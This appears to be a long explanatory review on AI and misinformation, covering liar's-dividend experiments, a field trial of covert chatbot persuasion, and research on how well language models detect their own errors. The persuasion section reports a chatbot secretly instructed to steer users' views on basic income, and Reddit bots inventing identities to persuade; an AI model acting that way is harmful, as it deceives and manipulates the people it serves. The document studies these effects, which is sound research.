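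The evidence that the video made people more suspicious is fairly weak. The significant result comes from an analysis that treated more than 7,000 judgements as separate, although each person made eight of them. When the researchers gave each person a single score for their tendency to answer "fake", the groups did not differ significantly. The video also gave no advice on how to spot a fake, so it was more like an alarming news report than a lesson, and many viewers wrote that they felt scared. A better lesson might not make people more suspicious, judging by the title of *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026).

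People who trust news less may still read more of it. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Readers who learned how hard it is to distinguish AI-generated images from real ones became more concerned about misinformation (by 0.3 standard deviations) and trusted news less (by 0.1), including the newspaper itself. Yet their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% at first. After five months, the newspaper had kept 1.1% more subscribers, which cut subscriber losses by about a third. The researchers suggest that reliable sources become more valuable when fakes are common. Readers of a respected newspaper already have such a source, so the result may not hold for people who distrust all news.

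Wack and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents worldwide were worried that AI could spread disinformation and manipulate opinion. The World Economic Forum ranked disinformation as the largest short-term threat in 2024 and 2025, according to *Disinformation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. In *On the same page?*, nearly a hundred European academics, fact-checkers and journalists broadly agreed on the risks, though the fact-checkers felt more confident about dealing with them. Such surveys measure concern, which can grow even if people don't encounter fakes more often. Tulin and colleagues point to research showing that people encounter misinformation less often than commonly assumed.

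### The liar's dividend

Someone caught on a real recording, such as a politician, can dismiss it as fake because everyone knows that fakes exist. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a problem of probability: the more common people think fakes are, the more credible a denial is.

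For example, suppose voters believe that 10 of every 100 damaging recordings are fake. If politicians deny every recording, a denial gives voters no new information, and they should think it has a 10% chance of being true. Now suppose that 80 of the 90 genuine recordings carry a digital signature that proves where they came from, so nobody can plausibly deny them. Half of the 20 unsigned recordings are fake, so a denial of one of these has a 50% chance of being true. Signatures would protect most genuine recordings but make it harder for a witness whose phone doesn't sign recordings to be believed.

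*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five experiments, run in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 Americans, that tested whether voters reward such denials. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians made offensive remarks. The politician then stayed silent or claimed that the story was misinformation. In making that claim, the politician either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed political opponents. Among people who read about the scandal in the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no reply opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a claim of misinformation.

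The effect was much less reliable when people saw the scandal on video. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) later found an effect using genuine videos of two American state politicians who slurred their words and were allegedly drunk.

| Experiment | Evidence | Compared with | Effect of crying "fake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Text | Silence | Support 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations higher |
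| Schiff and colleagues | Video | Silence | No significant gain in three of four tests; 0.14 higher in the other |
| Schiff and colleagues | Text | An apology | Support 0.10 standard deviations higher |
| Schiff and colleagues | Text | A simple denial | No significant difference |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Video | An apology | Leadership rating about 1.2 points higher on a 7-point scale |

Schiff and colleagues found only one significant gain in support for politicians who disputed video evidence. It came from blaming opponents, in an experiment run just after the 2022 elections. By then, the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen to 8%, from 22% in the first experiment. The researchers can't say whether awareness, the election or a different sample of participants explains the different result.

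Grohmann and colleagues' result is hard to interpret, despite its size. Their 182 participants were a convenience sample of German speakers, mostly students, who could not vote for either politician. An apology also confirms that the politician was drunk, so the gap may show how much admitting it hurts a politician rather than how much falsely calling the video a deepfake helps. People who read the deepfake claim were more likely to think the video was manipulated, but this accounted for only about 0.2 of the 1.2-point gap.

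Schiff and colleagues could not show that mentioning misinformation worked better than a simple denial, which politicians have always used, so AI's part in the text results is uncertain. Participants also saw the denial moments after the scandal, before anyone else could respond. When the researchers added a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim, the gain in support disappeared.

Calling a story fake did not significantly lower general trust in the media in Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, or when Schiff and colleagues compared it with saying nothing. Some people doubt real evidence without being told it is fake. In a separate task, Barari and colleagues found that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

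## A field test of covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use

In the persuasion experiments described so far, researchers chose the subject and asked people to discuss it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that it is unclear to what extent people would choose to have such long, fact-filled conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot for ordinary use and secretly told it to argue with some of them. A company could do the same to its customers with one hidden instruction, and less clumsily than in the Grok episode.

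### The three groups

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot, which the team built itself, ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5 and could search the web. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to it through paid tasks such as planning a trip. The team then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups for eight weeks:

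| Group | People | Chatbot during the eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against their view on universal basic income | Unrelated topic |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Unrelated topic |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Unmodified | Argued openly against their view on universal basic income |

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The model's hidden instruction was to watch for conversations about subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, and to add a sentence or two for or against the policy. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the remark fitted naturally. Velez and colleagues chose the policy because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday questions about money and work. AI companies might also want to promote it. A nonprofit chaired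 by OpenAI's Sam Altman has studied basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

### How often the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The team then added an economics story to each user's daily news digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page for all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group. Velez and colleagues estimate that reaching that share without the changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

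Even so, the chatbot raised the policy in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. It would have had fewer chances to bring up other political subjects. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, but immigration made up 0.3% and abortion 0.04%.

### The effect on opinions

At the end of the eight weeks, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The researchers compared the covert group's answers with those of the other two groups combined, all given before anyone in the open group had their persuasive conversation. They measured the effect of that conversation immediately afterwards.

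| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

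The covert effect would move an average person to about the 51st percentile of people the chatbot had not tried to persuade, compared with the 64th for the open conversation. It was statistically significant in the researchers' planned test, which checked only for movement in the intended direction. But the confidence interval runs from zero to about twice the estimate, and the researchers detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys. Even the top of the interval is less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

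### Why few openings are only part of the explanation

The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including the 40% who never saw basic income mentioned. If only the exposed people could be moved, the effect on them was:

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations

This is still about a sixth of 0.36. If a lack of openings had been the whole explanation, exposed people would have moved as far as people did in the open conversation, and the covert group's average would have been 0.60 × 0.36, or about 0.22.

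Velez and colleagues made a similar calculation with a stricter definition of exposure. They counted people only if the chatbot had argued its assigned side, since some of its remarks mentioned the policy without doing so. Among people who took the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share exposed in this way by 51 percentage points. This gives an effect of 0.068 for exposed people, about a fifth of the open conversation's effect, with an upper limit of 0.136. On these figures, missed exposure roughly halved the covert effect. The remaining difference, roughly fivefold, arose because exposed people changed their views less than people in the open conversation did.

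The covert arguments were short, but their total length doesn't seem to explain why they persuaded less. At a rate of 3.4%, the covert group's 92,308 conversations included about 3,100 mentions, or between three and four for each exposed person. At 54 words each, that is about 200 words per person, close to the length of the open chatbot's case. This estimate is rough because it multiplies an average by a median. It suggests that scattered remarks persuade less than the same amount of argument in one conversation, where the chatbot can answer objections. More remarks didn't help much either. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further.

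Timing accounts for some of the gap. People answered the questions straight after the open conversation, while a covert remark might have been weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099. These people weren't randomly selected, so the figure is only suggestive. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. As a result, it isn't known how much of the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

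In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for lower college fees. Support for such policies rose by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and 0.206 points of that remained after five weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.2 standard deviations. That is about three times the covert effect on exposed people, so the lasting difference is probably smaller than the tenfold gap.

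A chatbot that hides its aim can still persuade people who have set out to discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. With a random half, it followed a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, while the other half got a balanced account. The first group's opinions were 0.17 standard deviations more favourable at first and 0.10 three weeks later, but by the final survey the difference was 0.03 and no longer significant.

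### What users noticed

People in the covert group were somewhat more likely to say the chatbot seemed biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that manipulated its users could lose some of them.

The evidence for that is limited to what people said they would do. They trusted the chatbot about as much as the other groups did and did not send significantly more or fewer messages. All participants were also paid $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, which gave them a reason to stay. Noticing persuasion does not prevent it either. People rated the open chatbot as far more biased and more clearly intended to persuade, but it still shifted their views much further.

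### One policy, and an opinion about it

Support for basic income is an opinion, so the trial doesn't show whether a chatbot could quietly spread a false claim of the kind that Costello and colleagues tested. The social media test came closer to measuring a factual belief. Participants who got the one-sided chatbot agreed less that scientists consider social media harmful to mental health, and the difference was still about 0.1 standard deviations eight weeks later. Researchers disagree about how harmful social media is, so the chatbot didn't clearly give participants a false belief.

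Several features of the trial probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. People's views on the chosen policy should move easily, and the payments and added features created more openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a polarized issue or in a prominent election. But a determined company could use a less restrained instruction, train its model to persuade, or steer the chatbot towards biased sources. Its customers might have trusted the product for years, while the participants had used theirs for a month and knew that they might see persuasive material.

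Fewer than one in a thousand people invited joined the study. Those who did were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in the three states overall.

### Whether laboratory effects carry over to daily life

Some researchers think that persuasive AI will have little influence outside experiments. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult and changing their existing views is harder still. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don’t Panic (Yet)*, made a related argument about the 2024 elections, where generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted.

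It is hard to get people's attention with a political chatbot. Yale researchers used Facebook ads to offer people a dollar to talk about politics with an AI. The ads reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a feature in *Science*. If those 73 had changed their views as much as people did in the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would have gained about 15 supporters. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a midterm campaign whose chatbot texted voters and got a reply from 1.7% of them.

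Tadepalli also points out that Republicans bought most of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and an ad with AI-generated pictures has little in common with a chatbot that argues back.

But reaching people doesn't have to be expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of finding people to talk to, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still judged the current threat small because ordinary methods are much easier to expand, but they expected the risk to grow as more people use chatbots. A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't have to pay to reach its users.

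That is one reason others take the laboratory results more seriously. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Coached experts could match the AI only when it had to write at human speed and length. This is consistent with the field trial, where a limit of one or two sentences took away the AI's main advantage. The AI also raised nearly three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers, although Linch (2026) notes in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the donations were fractions of a pound.

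People may also resist an AI less than they resist a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to a language model about a matter of opinion, such as the best time of day to exercise, but some thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. The effect may not extend to politics, where Chen and colleagues found no difference between a chatbot that said it was human and one that said it was an AI.

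Linch thinks AI's effects outside the laboratory are probably modest, but cites an exception. Researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users, partly because they invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. However, the forum's users had asked to hear counterarguments, so the AI didn't need to create an occasion to persuade them.

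Chatbot users rarely offer that kind of invitation on politics. In a week of September 2026, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The people who do raise politics are also likely to be the most engaged, and such people's views are usually the hardest to change. But use may grow, and *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that if people spend enough time with AI, it could change their opinions a great deal without being unusually persuasive.

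Velez and colleagues accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. If a fifth of voters used one chatbot, and it moved 1% of them from one side to the other, the margin would change by 0.4 percentage points, which could decide only a very close race. This calculation assumes that the trial's estimate of one percentage point is accurate, but the estimate's confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

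### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The open conversation differed from the covert remarks in length, in who chose the subject and in when the survey questions were asked. A trial that varied these differences separately, and questioned everyone again a month later, would show which matter. The most informative case would be a full but one-sided answer to a user who has asked about politics, because a company could give such answers without forcing the subject into other conversations. If these answers had lasting effects and few unpaid users quit, the more worried researchers would have a strong case. Simon's view would gain support if the effects faded within weeks, or if few undecided people asked about politics.

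A further trial should include false factual claims and correct them for every participant at the end. It would also need about 18,000 respondents, seven times as many as took the final survey, to reduce the uncertainty about the hypothetical vote to plus or minus one percentage point.

AI companies already have records of how often people ask chatbots about politics and whether they come back. Covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could help detect it by regularly asking each chatbot the same political questions.

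## How well models know when they are wrong

A chatbot can warn a voter that a polling address may be wrong only if something distinguishes its wrong answers from its correct ones. The difference does not have to be visible in the text, and researchers have developed several ways to look for it.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to ask it for a number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, state the probability that each of their answers was correct. This method works with any chatbot, but the numbers are coarse. On one test, 91.4% of the probabilities from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The survey by Liu and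 colleagues describes an experiment in which three values made up more than 75% of the scores that models gave on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 produced more informative scores.

Researchers can also read the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter C shows how strongly the model favoured option C. Michael and colleagues point out that reasoning distorts this measure. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to come next, however doubtful the earlier steps were. In free text, the probability is also divided among different wordings, so a model that always names the library may still give a low probability to the exact phrase "the public library on Main Street".

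Sampling avoids the wording problem. Researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in how the software picks each word, and check whether the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. The drawback is that ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one.

The last approach uses the model's internal activity. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on the activity recorded as the model produced answers that were then marked right or wrong. The probe then predicts whether a new answer is right. Other methods apply a fixed formula to the activity and need no training. *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used such formulas to score each step of a solution to a mathematics problem. With the small model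 Qwen2.5-7B, the scores tracked which steps were correct on primary-school problems, but did so much less well on harder ones. Another AI model judged which steps were correct, and its mistakes may explain some of the decline.

### Semantic entropy, worked by hand

An early test of sampling, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), drew 200 answers to each question and measured how varied they were. Variety helped to predict errors but was not a robust measure, because larger models can give many different correct answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing the answers' meanings instead of their words.

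The method puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "The library" and "It's at the public library" would usually count as one meaning. If *p* is the share of the samples in each group, the version in *HalluScan* (2026) calculates:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose a model answers a question about a polling place ten times. Seven answers name the library, two name the school and one names the town hall. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is:

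−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms. For ten answers, entropy ranges from 0, when they all have the same meaning, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning.

The score is also 0 if all ten answers name the school but the voter should have gone to the library. A false answer that the model gives every time therefore gets the same score as a true one given every time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) explains that the calculation compares an answer only with the model's other answers.

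Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to catch arbitrary errors, which they call "confabulations", not all hallucinations. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" for almost the opposite, an error that persists however the question is worded. It calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model gets the question wrong as first asked but right in at least one rewording. Asking for the polling place in several different ways could expose semantic illusions, even if the model gives the same wrong answer each time the original question is repeated.

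### Errors that a model repeats every time

Models repeat the same error often enough to matter. In a pilot test in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers in about 12% of the cases where it hallucinated. The paper's remedy is to train models to vary their answers more when they are unsure, so that disagreement between the answers signals the uncertainty.

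Larger models may not solve the problem of consistent errors, the wrong answers a model repeats when asked the same question several times. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, consistent errors make up a growing share of the remaining errors, so checking whether a model's answers agree becomes less useful for finding them.

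*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. Its tests on Mistral models found more of these errors when the researchers made sampling less random, as did *HACK* (2025). Less random sampling makes answers more alike, whether or not they are true.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can be accurate on average and still be useless for spotting errors. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of correct answers, but it has no discrimination, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

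Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, for which zero is a perfect score. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from the model has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

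In the table, three imaginary models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| How the model reports confidence | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are right | 0 | 0.81 |
| 95% for all its right answers and 85% for all its wrong ones | 37 points | 1.00 |

The model in the last row is badly overconfident, but a developer could remove all its errors by showing only the answers above 90%. For the middle model, showing only the answers at 90% or above would leave 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and would hide 15 right answers. No cut-off would help the model in the top row. Rescaling the scores can often fix poor calibration, but it can't separate answers that share the same score.

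Discrimination also depends on when researchers ask a model for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models gave before and after solving a problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.500 to 0.791. The gains were modest for factual recall, which gives a model less to check than a written calculation does.

### Adjusting for how much the model knows

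AUROC is an imperfect measure of self-monitoring because it partly reflects how good a model is at the task itself. Psychologists adjust for skill with the ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′. Tulin and colleagues used *d*′ to measure how well people tell real headlines from fake ones. For a model, it measures how well the model tells right options from wrong ones. Meta-*d*′ is the level of skill at which an ideal observer, using all the available evidence to judge each answer, would have produced the model's confidence ratings.

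Suppose a model has a *d*′ of 2 and a meta-*d*′ of 1.2. The ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.6, so its confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers. Another model with a *d*′ of 1 and a meta-*d*′ of 0.9 has a ratio of 0.9. The second model is worse at the task, but its confidence reflects a larger share of the information behind its answers.

The survey by Liu and colleagues reports ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 when researchers used the confidence scores that models stated, and about 0.85 to 1.05 when they used token probabilities. The figures come from different models and tasks, but they suggest that models lose some information when they state their confidence as a number. The survey also describes a study in which AUROC and the ratio ranked the same models in exactly opposite orders. That study argued that applications relying on confidence should favour models with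 a high ratio.

That advice is questionable for a chatbot that answers the public. In the example above, the model with the lower ratio gives more right answers, and its confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones (1.2 against 0.9). The ratio is more useful for studying self-monitoring as an ability. It also works best with fixed answer options, while people usually ask chatbots open questions.

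### The price of staying silent

Yona and colleagues argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, rather than by recognizing which facts they lack. They conjecture that models may never be able to perfectly separate their true answers from their false ones, and call this limit the discrimination gap.

In a review of published AUROC values, most fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when it wrote biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

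To show what these values mean in practice, the researchers simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong. They then had it decline to answer whenever its confidence was too low, and raised the cut-off until only 5% were wrong. This also removed many correct answers:

| AUROC | Correct answers lost | Correct answers left, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% | 36 |
| 0.85 | About 28% | About 54 |
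| 0.95 or higher | Under 5% | More than 71 |

Yona and colleagues call this loss the "utility tax". Few developers are willing to accept it, because a chatbot that withheld half of its correct answers would frustrate users. The size of the loss depends on both the model's AUROC and how its confidence scores are distributed, so the researchers want developers to publish the full trade-off between errors and lost correct answers.

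Results from real models fit the simulation. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many mistakes. The models that made fewer errors on the questions they attempted did so by refusing often, and no model answered a large share of the questions with a low error rate.

This evidence shows what existing methods have achieved, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit. Yona and colleagues also cite mathematical proofs that no model can verify every truth. Those proofs rule out perfection, but they don't suggest that AUROC has to stop near 0.85. Several of the values the paper reviews come from old models.

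### Faithful uncertainty

As a remedy, Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", in which a model keeps answering but the doubt in its wording matches its internal doubt about each answer. If seven out of ten samples name the library, the model should say "It's probably the library" rather than "It's the library."

If a well-calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, it can avoid errors only by withholding the whole group, including the 60% that are right. With faithful uncertainty, it could give all of them as tentative answers. The researchers compare this with a doctor whom patients trust because she distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a suspicion.

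Faithfulness should be easier to achieve than truthfulness, because it requires the model's words to match its internal state and not the outside world, so all the information needed is already in the model. Current models still do it badly, and often sound certain when repeated samples give conflicting answers. A single confidence score may not be enough to choose the right wording, since a model can be unsure because the question is ambiguous, which calls for "Which election do you mean?", or because it lacks the fact, which calls for "I don't know that address."

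Yona and colleagues respond to researchers who believe that models already contain a usable representation of truth and that better probes will find it. If those researchers are right, developers should keep improving models' ability to tell correct answers from errors instead of settling for hedged errors. Yona and colleagues welcome the search but doubt that one representation covers every rare fact, since probes that work on one kind of question often fail on another. The search is also compatible with hedging, because a better probe would give a model a better signal of uncertainty to express.

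Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and would see constant hedging as incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can express doubt about a single date or line of code and state the rest plainly. That would make the hedging less intrusive, but their argument doesn't show that users would choose such a chatbot over one that sounds more confident.

The proposal also lowers the hallucination rate partly through how it defines hallucination. Yona and colleagues count only confident errors, so a model could hallucinate less while giving as many false addresses as before. Voters benefit only if they notice the model's expressed doubt and check the answer. Wording that faithfully reflects the model's uncertainty also can't flag an "honest mistake" that the model repeats every time.

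### Overconfidence and difficult questions

Across all of Michael and colleagues' tests, models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. These averages combine hard and easy questions, which gave very different results. To study this difference, the researchers created a test in which a model is told a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is close. The true probability comes from US life tables.

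When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern of errors. One explanation is that confidence changes with difficulty, but not enough, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. For false content, this is worse than the opposite pattern, because most wrong answers come from hard questions.

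Liu and colleagues find in their survey that overconfidence is widespread but not universal. In one study they describe, models were underconfident on a coaching task. In another, models were overconfident on several tasks and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how well they had done. In a few experiments, such as one on predicting the results of American football games, models judged their own answers better than people judged theirs, but those experiments often had fewer than 50 questions.

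### The effects of post-training and reasoning

Post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a chatbot, may contribute to overconfidence. Yona and colleagues say there is growing evidence that raw models contain well-calibrated signals and that post-training degrades them, but Liu and colleagues consider the question open. One comparison in their survey found that raw and chat versions of Llama 3 had nearly the same *d*′ and meta-*d*′. The chat version's ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ was slightly lower, and the difference was larger on scientific questions than on history or politics.

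Results for reasoning models conflict. In the life-expectancy test, the correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for six chat models. But a study in Liu and colleagues' survey found that long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging their own answers. Another found that reasoning models were no better than other models at predicting whether they would succeed at a task.

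Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the disagreement. In the life-expectancy test, guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within 20. Judging whether a long argument contains a mistake is a different skill, and a model that has just written the argument may judge it sound even when it isn't. The study that found harm from long reasoning used only puzzles about manipulating digits, so its results may have little bearing on news or elections.

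### Training that rewards accurate self-assessment

Developers can train models to judge themselves better, but giving them examples of doubt to copy isn't enough. For instance, the examples might teach a model to say "I'm not sure" when asked for the address of a certain polling place. If the model already knows the address, or learns it later, it has been trained to express doubt about something it knows. Yona and colleagues call this the "bootstrapping paradox", which arises because the examples are fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training.

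Rewards can avoid the problem by comparing a model's confidence with its current performance. One suitable measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability *c* and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is:

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when the model's stated confidence, *c*, equals its chance of being right, *p*. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, stating 90% confidence instead of 60% worsens its expected score from 0.24 to 0.33.

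The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several attempts to improve self-assessment. Training on examples of well-judged confidence improved calibration and the ability to choose the likelier of two answers, but the skill carried over to new kinds of task only if the training had covered several kinds. "Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback" makes a model's accuracy in predicting its own performance part of the training signal. This produced large gains in faithful uncertainty, which carried over to other tasks. Even a prompt telling a model that it was good at judging its own uncertainty brought moderate gains.

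These gains are mostly in faithfulness rather than discrimination. Training can teach a model to report uncertainty it already represents, but it can't easily create uncertainty about an answer the model gives every time. According to the survey, results are also hard to compare because studies use such different tasks, prompts and measures of confidence.

### Results from newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some of the questions were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

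| | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer with internet access | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 at standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5 at low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guesses with 25% confidence | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, had by far the worst score, so calibration doesn't always improve with each release.

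The best models could, to some extent, tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, its Brier score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was considerably better. But the test mixed calculations with deliberately unknowable questions, such as the colour of a kiosk, and recognizing that such a question is unknowable is easier than noticing that a plausible address is wrong.

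More recent results come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge for which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of all the questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. When it didn't have the right answer, it was more likely to give a wrong one than to hold back.

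By contrast, two Gemini 4 models each had a hallucination rate of only 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, so each model gave wrong answers to fewer than 5% of all questions. Their net scores were no higher than 64, the third-best result, so they answered at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

A model may have a low hallucination rate because it recognizes the limits of its knowledge well, or because it declines to answer very often. LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, at 8%, even though it is tiny by current standards and probably knows far less than the others. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could make the Gemini models answer the questions they had declined. If most of those answers were wrong, the models would have much better discrimination than Yona and colleagues found in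 earlier work. If many were right, the models would have been withholding correct answers, a loss known as the utility tax.

### Which false claims would show up as doubt

Tests of self-monitoring often use rare facts. A typical question in the research that Yona and colleagues discuss is which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series. A model that hasn't learned such a fact has no particular wrong answer to favor, so its guesses tend to differ. Confidence signals should therefore work comparatively well on similar facts, such as the polling place for one precinct.

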